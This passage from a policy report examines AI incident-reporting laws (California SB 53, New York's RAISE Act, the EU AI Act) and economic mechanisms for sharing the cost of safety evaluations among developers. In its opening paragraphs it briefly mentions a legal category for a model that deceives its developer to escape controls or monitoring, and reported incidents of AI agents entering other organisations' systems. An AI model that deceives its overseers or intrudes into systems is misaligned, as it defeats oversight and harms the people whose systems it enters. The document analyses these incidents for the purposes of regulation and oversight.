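Compulsory reporting could overcome each company's preference for silence, but current laws cover few incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

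Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the Hugging Face break-in met all parts of the fourth definition. A state official told legislators in August 2026 that it did not meet the threshold for a report. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which agents had entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI once opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

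New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident as California. New York's RAISE Act was signed in its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act lets a new state office make detailed rules, so the office may be able to ask for more than the brief report the Act requires. Large developers will also each pay a proportional share of the cost of administering the Act's disclosure rules, so they cannot leave that cost to their rivals (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

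The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. The code is therefore more likely than California's law to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

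| Law | Position in December 2026 | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

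A California incident report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Another developer could learn little from these items even if it saw the report.

Rival developers have no right to see each other's incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. EU rules also protect confidential information, though Arnold and Llerena point out that the rules allow exchanges with foreign governments that sign confidentiality agreements. None of these provisions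 gives a competing safety team the technical details it would need to change its tests.

Fines may be too small to overcome a developer's fear of exposure. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the example at the start of this section, reporting had an expected cost of $2.02 million, so the developer would rather pay California's maximum fine. A company caught hiding an incident would suffer more than a fine, but because the fine alone can be less than the cost of reporting, penalties need to be combined with confidential treatment, which lowers that cost.

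California is already reconsidering its approach. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that the state still has to ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

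Sending more reports to government would not automatically help other developers. The Forum stays out of compulsory reporting and advises against systems in which sharing information with rivals accidentally creates a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That concern is reasonable, but it also suits companies that would prefer regulators to know less. At present, the Forum's members can learn from one another without telling the government, which can in turn receive a report without warning other developers. Arnold and Llerena propose that governments pass on vulnerabilities to the companies at risk. If a regulator did this quickly and without identifying the source, developers would benefit from one another's reports, and none could read the others' while withholding those it was legally required to file.

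## Which mechanisms could make developers contribute?

A reporting law makes a developer hand over information it already has, but someone has to pay for a new evaluation suite before it exists, and only the developers know what it would be worth to them. Each developer pays too little when it decides alone, so economists have designed rules that change what a developer gains by contributing.

Suppose an evaluation suite costs $12 million and is worth $9 million to developer P, $3 million to Q and $2 million to R. The suite can't be built in part, so the developers would get nothing for $11 million. Together they value it at $14 million, so they should build it and share a gain of $2 million. None would build it alone, because even P would be paying $12 million for something worth $9 million.

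### Pledges with refunds

An organiser could ask each developer for a pledge and collect the money only if the pledges reach $12 million. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analysed this arrangement. Suppose P pledges $8 million, Q $2.5 million and R $1.5 million. These pledges are stable because a developer that pledged less would save money but lose the suite, and one that pledged more would get nothing for the extra money. Developers need not fear paying for a project that fails to reach its target, and none can rely on the other two, whose pledges alone would fall short.

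Many other sets of pledges are stable too. P might pay anything from $7 million to $9 million, Q from $1 million to $3 million, and R from nothing to $2 million, as long as the total is $12 million. The developers therefore have $2 million to bargain over.

It is also stable for every developer to pledge nothing. If Q and R pledge nothing, P would have to pay the whole $12 million, so it pledges nothing either. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that no developer would pledge more than the suite is worth to it, even by mistake, and that each allows for small mistakes by the others. P can then work out that Q and R will pledge at most $5 million between them. The suite can't be funded if P pledges less than $7 million, and a pledge of $7 million costs P nothing if the others pledge too little. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that only sets of pledges that fund the suite survive this reasoning.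 A company's board might not reason this far, and might wait to see what its rivals do.

The proof also assumes that each developer knows what the suite is worth to the others. Suppose P thinks there is a 70% chance that Q and R will pledge $5 million in total and a 30% chance that they will pledge $4 million. If P pledged $8 million, the pledge would always succeed and P would gain $1 million. If P pledged $7 million, it would gain $2 million 70% of the time, or $1.4 million on average. P would therefore pledge $7 million, and 30% of the time the developers would fail to build a suite that they should have built.

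Pledges work less well if the organiser can build part of the suite with part of the money. In an example adapted from the same paper, two developers each value a first module at $1 million and a second at $0.7 million. The first costs $1 million to build and the second costs $1.3 million, so both are worth building. But if the developers pledge the full $2.3 million, at least one must pledge $1.15 million or more. That developer can withdraw $1 million and lose only the second module, which it values at $0.7 million. The organiser can fix this by raising money for one module at a time and stopping at the first round that falls short.

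### A bonus for pledging to a project that fails

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes a solution to the problem of zero pledges, in which an organiser offers people a contract. If enough people sign, they pay and the organiser provides the good. If too few sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those who did.

In the example, the organiser could ask P for $8 million, Q for $2.5 million and R for $1.5 million, and promise each signer a $100,000 bonus if anyone refuses. If Q and R sign, P gains $1 million by signing and nothing by refusing. If either of them refuses, P still gains $100,000 by signing. P should therefore sign regardless of what it expects the others to do, and so should Q and R. If all three sign, the organiser pays no bonus.

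Dominant assurance contracts have some experimental support. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which they increased the supply of public goods, and Tabarrok reports further successful tests in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). According to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, bonuses reserved for early contributors worked best. In theory organisers never pay a bonus, but in practice they pay one about 33% of the time. If one developer refused in a third of campaigns, the organiser would owe the other two a total of $200,000 each time, or about $67,000 per campaign on average, which a philanthropist could easily afford for a $12 million suite.

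The organiser still has to guess what each developer will pay. If it asks Q for $3.5 million, Q will refuse when it expects the others to sign, and the organiser will owe P and R their bonuses. Tabarrok also analysed a version in which people's values are private and the organiser wants to maximise its profit. In one example with many people, the good costs nothing to produce and everyone places some value on it, yet the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. A non-profit organiser could ask for less and succeed more often. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts will rarely raise large sums because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. An organiser could easily identify three developers, but would still find it hard to estimate how much each values the evaluations.

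In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) also object that Tabarrok's result depends on the good suddenly becoming valuable when funding reaches the target. An evaluation suite with 95 good tasks is nearly as useful as one with 100, so developers would have to believe that the organiser would refuse to build the smaller suite if funding fell short.

### A tax that rewards honesty

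Clarke (1971) proposed a tax that gives people a reason to report truthfully what the suite is worth to them, which pledges and bonuses do not reveal. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains how the tax works for a choice between two options. It is often called a pivotal tax because anyone whose report changes the decision pays it.

Suppose each developer agrees to pay an equal share of the cost, $4 million, if the group builds the suite. Each then reports how much the suite is worth to it. P reports $9 million, a net gain of $5 million, while Q and R report values that imply net losses of $1 million and $2 million. The gain exceeds the combined losses by $2 million, so the group builds the suite. Without P, the other two would have rejected it and avoided their joint loss of $3 million, so P pays an extra $3 million. Q and R pay nothing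 extra because removing either one's report would not have changed the decision.

P cannot gain by lying. If it reported $8 million, it would still pay the extra $3 million, which depends only on what Q and R report. If it reported less than $7 million, the group would reject the suite and P would lose its gain of $2 million. Q could stop the suite by reporting that it was worth nothing to it, but because that report would change the decision, Q would have to pay $3 million to avoid a loss of $1 million. Q would pay this even though the group had built nothing. Fryxell, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, considers this feature of Clarke's rule unfair.

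The tax produces the right decision, but Q and R lose by joining. Q pays $4 million for something worth $3 million to it, and R pays $4 million for something worth $2 million. P's $3 million tax would exactly cover their losses, but using it to compensate them would give them a reason to understate their values. Q, for example, could report a value of $2 million instead of $3 million. P's tax would then rise to $4 million, and Q would collect $2 million for a real loss of $1 million.

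Tideman and Tullock conclude that the organiser must waste the extra money or give it to people who did not take part. They add that sharing it equally does little harm when there are more than about 100 voters, but that does not help a group of three developers. If the money leaves the group, P, Q and R together pay $15 million for a suite worth $14 million to them, so they would have been better off without the suite.

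In another version of the tax, the developers have no fixed shares, and each pays the cost of the suite minus what the others say it is worth to them. P pays the $12 million cost minus the $5 million reported by Q and R, or $7 million. Q pays $1 million and R pays nothing. Each gains $2 million and has no reason to lie about what the suite is worth to it, but the payments total only $8 million of the $12 million needed.

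| Developer | Value of the suite | Refundable pledge | Pivotal tax with equal shares | Pivotal tax without fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $9 million | $8 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Q | $3 million | $2.5 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| R | $2 million | $1.5 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Total | $14 million | $12 million | $15 million | $8 million |

A sponsor could cover the missing $4 million, but the developers could then exploit the sponsor by agreeing to lie. If all three reported a value of $10 million, any two reports would together exceed the cost, so nobody would pay anything. Tideman and Tullock acknowledge that coalitions can exploit the process. The risk is greater when the participants are a few companies whose executives know one another.

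### What no voluntary scheme can guarantee

The failures in the table are examples of a general result. When developers' values are private, no scheme can guarantee all of the following:

- Honesty is each developer's best choice, whatever the others do.
- The group builds the suite exactly when its total value exceeds its cost.
- The payments exactly cover the cost.
- No developer loses by joining.

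Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that private information rules out full efficiency in a standard exchange economy if participation is voluntary and honesty is always the best choice, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey published with that year's Nobel prize in economics. For public goods, *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem* cites a proof that only taxes of Clarke's general type make honesty always the best choice and lead to the right decision. The payments under these taxes balance only by chance.

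Designers can give up one of the four guarantees to secure others. Refundable pledges cover the cost exactly and leave nobody worse off, but developers have reason to hide how much they value the evaluations. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a scheme can reach the right decision and balance its budget if honesty only has to be each participant's best strategy on average, given what they expect of the others. Some participants would still rather stay out, so the scheme works only if joining is compulsory, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

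George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when a scheme is voluntary, so that everyone must agree, the chance of funding a project falls towards zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests that this may help to explain why English villages, which did not require unanimity, drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which did. Six developers are few enough that a voluntary agreement may succeed, but none of these rules guarantees it.

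### Matching and quadratic funding

An outside sponsor can make agreement much easier. If a government offered slightly more than $3 million towards the suite, P would be willing to pay the rest alone. P would otherwise have built nothing, so the grant would not replace P's own money, unlike the grant in the example of developer A. Dollar-for-dollar matching would also work, since P would pay $6 million for something worth $9 million to it, but the sponsor would have to pay $6 million too. Q and R would pay nothing in either case.

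Quadratic funding gives the smaller contributors a reason to pay as well. Buterin and colleagues propose that a project receive

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. The sponsor pays the difference between this amount and what the contributors gave. If P gives $4.96 million, Q $0.55 million and R $0.24 million, the formula produces $12 million, of which the sponsor pays about $6.2 million.

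The formula gives a larger top-up per extra dollar to developers who receive a smaller share of the benefit. At these contributions, another dollar from P adds $1.56 to the fund, one from Q adds $4.67, and one from R adds $7. R receives one seventh of the suite's total value, so the sevenfold return compensates it for the benefit its dollar brings to the others. Buterin and colleagues prove that, for goods that can be provided in any amount, this leads to efficient total funding if contributors act separately and ignore their own part in paying for the sponsor's top-up.

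The developers cannot easily fund that top-up themselves. If P, Q and R split the $6.2 million equally, R would pay about $2.3 million in total for a suite worth $2 million to it, so it would rather stay out. The sponsor therefore has to be a donor or a government that can tax the developers.

The developers could also take far more from the sponsor than it intended. Suppose P secretly gives Q and R money so that each of the three can contribute $1.33 million. Together they would pay $4 million instead of $5.8 million, the fund would still receive $12 million, and the sponsor's bill would rise to $8 million. If each contributed $4 million, the fund would receive $36 million, including $24 million from the sponsor. The suite would cost $12 million, and the remaining $24 million could pay for work the developers would otherwise have bought themselves.

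Members of a large cartel are tempted to cheat one another. Buterin and colleagues give an example with limited matching, in which a member of a 100-person cartel saves $1,000 by not contributing and loses only $199 of its payout. But three frontier developers can check one another's payments and stop cooperating in other areas with any developer that cheats, so their repeated dealings can sustain collusion as well as an honest agreement.

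A sponsor can limit its losses by applying the formula to only part of the funding. If the fund receives 10% of the quadratic amount plus 90% of the actual contributions, three payments of $4 million produce $14.4 million instead of $36 million. But the honest contributions of $4.96 million, $0.55 million and $0.24 million would then produce only $6.4 million, too little to pay for the suite. Audits and penalties are better protection, though the auditor would have to distinguish an ordinary research partnership from a secret exchange of money.

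### Shutting out developers that don't pay

The organiser does not need a sponsor if it can keep non-payers from using the suite. Tabarrok shows that excluding non-payers strengthens his contract, because someone who refuses to sign gets neither the good nor the bonus. Signing is then the best choice even if the project can go ahead without that person. In the example, Q would pay $2.5 million for access, since it would otherwise have no suite.

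An organiser that can exclude developers who don't pay still has to decide what to charge, and no single membership fee would cover the cost of this suite. A fee of $2 million would raise $6 million from all three developers, a fee of $3 million would raise the same amount from P and Q, and a fee of $9 million would raise $9 million from P alone. The organiser therefore needs to charge developers different fees, which again gives them a reason to understate how much they value the suite. The Frontier Model Forum can apparently charge every member $500,000 because the sum is trivial for all of them, but a flat fee would be much harder to set for a suite that cost tens of millions.

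Excluding developers that won't pay for testing can also reduce safety, because their models may be the ones that most need it. Exclusion is better suited to conveniences, such as early results or a place in the queue, than to tests that could prevent a disaster.

### Making payment compulsory

Developers cannot opt out of a levy. If a government charged P, Q and R in proportion to what the suite is worth to them, P would pay about $7.7 million, Q $2.6 million and R $1.7 million, and all three would gain. Since the government does not know those values, it would have to base the charge on something it can observe, such as revenue or training compute. New York's RAISE Act already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules.

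A levy does not show whether the suite is worth building. If the suite were worth only $9 million to the developers in total, a levy could still raise the $12 million, and they would lose $3 million. The public might gain more than that, but officials would have to judge whether it would, perhaps with advice from the companies they were charging. A national levy also misses foreign developers unless the law applies it to every developer that sells in the country.

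The prospect of compulsion can make even a voluntary agreement easier to reach. The usual impossibility results assume that anyone who rejects a scheme can block the project. Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, assumes instead that the group falls back on a majority vote with equal shares of the cost, and finds that in some cases everyone can then agree to an efficient scheme. In the example, Q and R would vote against paying $4 million each, so the prospect of a vote would put no pressure on them. But if the suite were worth $5 million to Q, P and Q would outvote R, which would have to pay $4 million for something worth $2 million to it. R would then prefer a scheme that charged it $3 million. A government that wants developers to fund tests together might therefore achieve more by credibly planning a levy than by inviting them to cooperate.

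### Insurance fees that pay for research

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining a compulsory charge with quadratic funding. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a set level of computing power, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk.

A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the estimates. To encourage honesty, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers would still want to understate the risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting its fee. A developer could then lower its fee only by persuading its rivals to understate the risks. Trout also suggests fining collusion heavily,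 rewarding whistleblowers and making sure most respondents are independent experts.

Developers would then contribute to the safety research projects they found useful, and the government would add money from the fees according to the quadratic funding formula. For the $12 million suite, the fees could supply the missing $6.2 million. This would remove the need to find a sponsor, because developers have to pay the insurance fee whether or not they contribute to the suite. Safety research would also become more valuable to them, since reducing the estimated risk would lower their fees.

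But the same incentive could discourage evaluations. A new safeguard would tend to lower the experts' estimates, while a test that revealed an unexpected danger would raise them. Developers might therefore direct their contributions, and the public money that follows, towards projects likely to produce reassuring results. The government could counter this by reserving part of the money for tests chosen by independent experts.

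The plan would also bring together a few developers, the setting in which quadratic funding is easiest to exploit. Trout accepts that it would need defences against collusion and fraud, and calls for more tests of both the survey method and the funding formula. The compulsory fee is the more dependable part of the proposal. A government could keep the fee and distribute the money through ordinary grants. It would lose some information about what developers find useful, but developers would have no formula to exploit.

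### A shared insurer

An insurer that covered several developers could save money by paying for joint research. Suppose the $14 million that P, Q and R would gain from the suite consists entirely of avoided accident claims, and one insurer fully covers all three developers. Paying $12 million for the suite would save that insurer $14 million in claims. If each developer had a different insurer, none would save enough to pay for the suite alone, and the insurers would face the developers' original problem of how to share the cost.

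Trout (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, based on a review of other industries. The greatest benefit would come from a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. It could inspect its members, adjust their premiums to their risks and fund safety research. Trout argues that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover. The law should also bar developers from meeting this requirement with insurers they each own alone, since P's private insurer would consider only P's $9 million.

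The insurer's incentive depends on how much of the loss it would pay. If its policies covered half of the losses in the example, the suite would save the insurer only $7 million, so it would not build the suite. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer or its insurer owned, and neither would have a financial reason to prevent the part of the loss it could not pay. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for the loss. Critics cited in the article point to insurers that won customers by setting premiums too low, or encouraged clients to complete checklists instead of reducing risk.

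A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but members of a mutual might still vote for low premiums and easy inspections. Trout, who made the proposal, also has an interest in the market as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the research. Even so, the basic argument is sound. An organisation that pays for accidents at several companies has more reason to finance a common test than any of those companies has alone. The proposal depends largely on the legal requirement, because without it the developer that expects to gain least from cover would stay out.

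### A fee for arranging cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a way to raise money without forcing developers to pay. A matchmaker would arrange deals in which rival labs share computing power, data or technical discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The fee is "Pigouvian" because, like a pollution tax, it is supposed to equal the harm the deal causes to others by speeding up the race.

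Labs would use the matchmaker only if its fee were lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Suppose a deal is worth $100 million to two labs and would cost them $30 million to arrange directly. They would accept a fee of $20 million. But if the deal did $50 million of harm by contributing to the race, the correct fee would be $50 million, and the labs would save money by arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko proposes excluding labs that do this from later deals, which would deter them only if they expected enough good deals in future.

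The model focuses on a range of conditions in which labs race to release a system even though each can expect to lose by it. Alignment research makes a safe release more likely and gradually narrows this range. Kapelko proves that the range closes in a finite time if the research does not advance capabilities too much, but a lab could release its system before then. When little research is happening at the start, doubling the number of deals shortens this time by only about 30%.

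The plan fails if too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable. Let ρ be the share of the work that has this effect. In the simpler version of the model, the fund can overtake the race only if

ρ < a/(a + b)

where a combines the factors that make the research effective and the time available for it, and b combines the amount of safety work still needed with the speed at which leaked research advances capabilities. If a and b are equal, up to half of the work can leak. If b is three times as large as a, the limit is a quarter. Above the limit, the matchmaker cannot rescue the plan by arranging more deals, because each one adds more to the race than the research can offset. In a stricter version, a very large number of deals makes things worse even when only a little of the work leaks.

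Kapelko would therefore finance only projects whose results are weakly correlated with models' general abilities. This rule would be awkward for safety evaluations, because tests of hacking or biology measure abilities, and scores tend to rise as models become more capable. The rule might exclude a test that gives useful warnings, yet allow a project whose scores looked unrelated to capabilities but whose methods helped developers train better models. Reviewers would need to consider what a developer could do with the results, and might withhold detailed findings from the teams that train models.

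The matchmaker's income also depends on deals that speed up AI development, so it would lose money if labs slowed down. Refundable pledges with a small bonus would be simpler for a suite that three developers already want, and would raise the $12 million without first helping the developers build more capable models.

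## How should the bill be divided?

Refundable pledges can pay for a suite without settling in advance who pays what, so the developers might still be bargaining when the suite was out of date. A cost allocation rule settles the shares in advance. A good rule has four properties:

- The payments add up to the cost.
- No developer or group of developers would pay less by leaving and building its own tests.
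- Developers in the same position pay the same.
- The shares depend on something that a company can't easily manipulate.

### Three developers with different needs

Suppose there are three new developers, A, B and C. A needs only biology tests, which cost $4 million to build. B needs biology and cyber (hacking) tests, which cost $7 million together. C needs both of these and autonomy tests, which measure how well a model can act without human direction. C's full suite costs $12 million. If each developer built its own suite, they would spend $23 million in total. C's suite contains everything that A and B need, so sharing it would save $11 million.

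If the developers split the bill equally, each pays $4 million. A gains nothing, because it could build biology tests alone for the same price. A and B together would pay $8 million for tests that they could build as a pair for $7 million, so they could leave, save $1 million and let C pay for its own suite.

Fees in proportion to revenue can be worse. Suppose A earns half of the three companies' revenue, C a third and B a sixth. A's bill is $6 million, but its own tests would cost $4 million, so it leaves. The suite still costs $12 million because B and C need biology tests, and they now pay all of it between them instead of $6 million. They would have been better off charging A any fee up to $4 million.

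Economists use the term "core" for all the ways of dividing a bill that give no developer or group of developers a reason to leave. Here, A can pay at most $4 million, and A and B together at most $7 million. C therefore pays at least $5 million, which is the cost of the autonomy tests that only C needs.

| Division ($ million) | A | B | C | Who would leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suites | 4 | 7 | 12 | – |
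| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | A and B together |
| Shares of revenue | 6 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Shapley value | 1.33 | 2.83 | 7.83 | Nobody |

### The Shapley value

The rule in the last row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Suppose the developers join one at a time and each pays whatever its arrival adds to the bill. If A joins first, it pays $4 million for biology tests. B then adds $3 million for cyber tests, and C adds $5 million for autonomy tests. But A would pay nothing if it arrived after C, so the Shapley value averages each developer's charge over every possible order.

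| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2.83 | 7.83 |

Calculating the Shapley value for ten developers would normally mean averaging over more than 3.6 million orders in which they could join. If the suite is made of separate tests, the same result comes from splitting the cost of each test equally among the developers that need it. In the three-developer example, A, B and C share the $4 million for biology, B and C share the $3 million for cyber, and C alone pays the $5 million for autonomy.

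The developers can split the cost of each test unequally and still keep everyone in the arrangement. A group that left would have to pay the full cost of every test its members need, and it never pays more than that by staying. The developers could therefore divide the cost of each test by revenue among those who need it, which would charge A $2 million, B $1.67 million and C $8.33 million. The earlier revenue formula gave A a reason to leave only because it charged A for tests it didn't need.

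The Shapley value divides a bill without accounting for what the tests are worth. Suppose the autonomy tests cost $5 million and are worth $4 million to C, and A and B would each gain $1 million from knowing that C had run them. The tests are worth $6 million in total, which is more than they cost, but C would drop them rather than pay for them alone. C might also deny needing them.

Developers can also drop out one after another. Suppose the biology tests, still costing $4 million, are worth $1 million to A, $1.9 million to B and $3 million to C. A refuses to pay its $1.33 million share. The price for the other two rises to $2 million each, so B refuses, and C won't pay $4 million alone. Nobody gets the tests, even though they are worth a combined $5.9 million to the three developers. *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) compares two kinds of rule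 for dividing costs. The first exactly covers the cost but may leave out users who should be included, while the second includes the right users but may not cover the cost. Under both, users have no reason to lie about what access is worth to them.

### Serial cost sharing

A shared red-teaming facility raises a different problem, because one developer's heavy use can make everybody's time more expensive. Once the facility's own staff are busy, it has to hire scarcer specialists. Suppose Q days of work cost $1,000 × Q², and A, B and C book 10, 20 and 30 days. The 60 days cost $3.6 million, or $60,000 a day. If all three paid that daily price, A would owe $0.6 million, B $1.2 million and C $1.8 million. If C then doubled its booking, the price would rise to $90,000 a day, and A's bill would go up by half even though A still booked 10 days.

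Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, propose a formula that protects the smaller users. If n users want amounts q₁, q₂ and so on, from smallest to largest, and K is the cost of a given total, the two smallest users pay

x₁ = K(nq₁)/n

x₂ = x₁ + [K((n − 1)q₂ + q₁) − K(nq₁)]/(n − 1)

and the pattern continues up to the largest user. For the three developers it works like this:

1. Suppose everyone wanted only A's 10 days. The 30 days would cost $0.9 million, so each pays $0.3 million. That is A's whole bill.
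2. Now suppose B and C both wanted 20 days. The total of 50 days would cost $2.5 million, and B and C split the extra $1.6 million. B's bill comes to $1.1 million.
3. C's last 10 days bring the cost to $3.6 million. C pays the extra $1.1 million, which makes its bill $2.2 million.

If C doubles its booking to 60 days, its bill rises to $6.7 million and the others' bills stay the same. Moulin and Shenker show that under this formula, users who choose their amounts separately have exactly one stable outcome, and no group can improve on it by acting together. No other smooth formula always leads to a single stable outcome.

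These results assume that cost rises faster than use. That may be true of specialists' time, but most evaluation suites have a large upfront cost and a roughly constant cost per run. For these suites, the formula splits the upfront cost equally and charges each developer for its own runs, but the proof about incentives no longer applies.

The same approach can divide the cost of a suite if the group can exclude developers from tests they haven't paid for. Moulin (1994), in *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public-Goods*, describes a cautious rule for goods that everyone can use, under which the group produces only the lowest amount that anyone requests and splits its cost equally. When each addition costs more than the last, nobody gains by lying about how much they want. In the first example, the developers would build only the biology tests, at $1.33 million per developer, and B and C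 would go without the other tests they want. With exclusion, B and C can add cyber tests for themselves and C can add autonomy tests, which brings the bills back to $1.33 million for A, $2.83 million for B and $7.83 million for C.

### What to base the fees on

Administration, security and an incident database serve every member, so their costs can't easily be assigned to particular users and a consortium needs another way to divide them. Each of the usual methods favours some members over others. Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights, are a particular difficulty because they may have expensive models but earn little from them.

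| Basis | Who gains | What it discourages | Start-ups | Open-weight developers | Late joiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | Large companies | Small companies from joining | Pay the most relative to income | Pay as much as richer rivals | Get past work free unless they pay an entry fee |
| Revenue | Companies with few sales | Reporting income as AI income | Pay little at first | Pay little if they give models away | Pay more as they grow |
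| Training compute | Efficient developers, and those that adapt other companies' models | Large training runs and full reporting of them | Pay little unless they train very large models | Pay in full, even without sales | Avoid charges for past training |
| Number of models | Companies with one main model | Separate releases, and submitting minor models | Usually pay little | Pay more if they publish many sizes | Pay only for new models |
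| Use of the suite | Companies that test little | Testing | Pay for what they use | Pay for their own tests, not for versions that others make | Help pay for past work if the price includes it |
| Assessed risk | Companies with safer models | Taking risks, but also looking for them | Have little record to judge | Probably pay more, since users can remove safeguards | Start without a record |

Equal dues are the hardest to manipulate, but they suit only small bills. If six companies split a $12 million evaluation suite equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 10% for one that earns $20 million.

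Revenue is a better measure of ability to pay, but a company that sells AI inside a search engine or office software has some freedom to decide how much of its income counts as AI revenue. Basing the charge on the whole company's revenue would avoid this problem, but Google's advertising revenue would then increase its share of the bill. Revenue can also arrive long after a model becomes dangerous, so a lab with a very capable model and no product would pay nothing.

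Training compute is a better guide to what a model can do, and California already uses it to decide which developers its law covers. But a fee that started at a fixed amount of compute would encourage developers to stop just below it. Developers would also argue about whether to count failed runs or the compute used to produce training data. If a company adapted a rival's open-weight model, its version might need the same tests as the original, but the company would pay almost nothing because adapting it took little compute.

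Charging per model makes sense because each new model costs money to test. But developers decide what counts as a new model, so one might avoid a fee by calling a large update the same model, while an honest rival paid for five sizes of a similar system.

Charging for use can discourage the testing the suite was built for. In the earlier example of five developers, spreading the $4 million building cost over 15 models adds about $267,000 to the $1 million cost of testing each one. A developer that would pay up to $1.2 million to test a minor model then leaves it untested, which raises the price for the rest. It is better to collect the building cost through annual dues and charge only the running cost for each test.

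Risk-based fees reward developers for making safer models but, like Trout's insurance fee, they discourage tests that might find new dangers. They also require an assessor that every member trusts.

Combining approaches would avoid the worst of these problems. The developers that use a test could split the cost of building it according to a few broad revenue bands, and each could pay for its own runs at cost. With bands, small changes in a company's reported revenue would not affect its share unless it was near a boundary.

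### How the EU divides the cost of chemical data

Chemical companies have had to share safety costs with their rivals for years. The EU's REACH regulation requires companies that make or import the same substance to share data and register it jointly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) sets the terms:

- A company pays only for information that it has to submit for its own registration.
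- The companies must list the cost of each item of data and justify their administrative costs.
- They must agree on a cost-sharing model that applies to current and future registrants.
- If they can't agree, each pays an equal share of the costs required for its participation.
- When another company joins, the earlier ones get part of their money back.

Under the rule on what a company pays for and the default of equal shares, A would pay $1.33 million, B $2.83 million and C $7.83 million. The EU's fallback is effectively the Shapley value.

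Chemical companies have an advantage over AI developers, because REACH specifies what information each company needs. The requirements rise with the quantity that a company makes or imports, in four tonnage bands. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says in its guidance that charging one flat fee for all four is normally unfair. No law requires AI developers to run cyber tests, so a consortium would have to decide when a developer needs them, for example by setting a minimum score on a cheap screening test. Chemical companies can also share results, since a study of a substance applies to everyone who sells it, whereas AI developers can share a test but need a separate result for each model.

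When negotiations fail, a company can complain to ECHA. ECHA examines how hard each side tried to reach a fair and transparent agreement, and can then let the complainant rely on the disputed studies. Lexgo, a legal news site, reported 25 published decisions under REACH. The most common complaints included unexplained costs, prices that were not adjusted for tonnage, and unjustified annual increases in the price of a letter of access, which gives a company the right to rely on the shared data. In an April 2022 decision listed by ECHA, the successful complainant had challenged the breakdown of both data and administrative costs.

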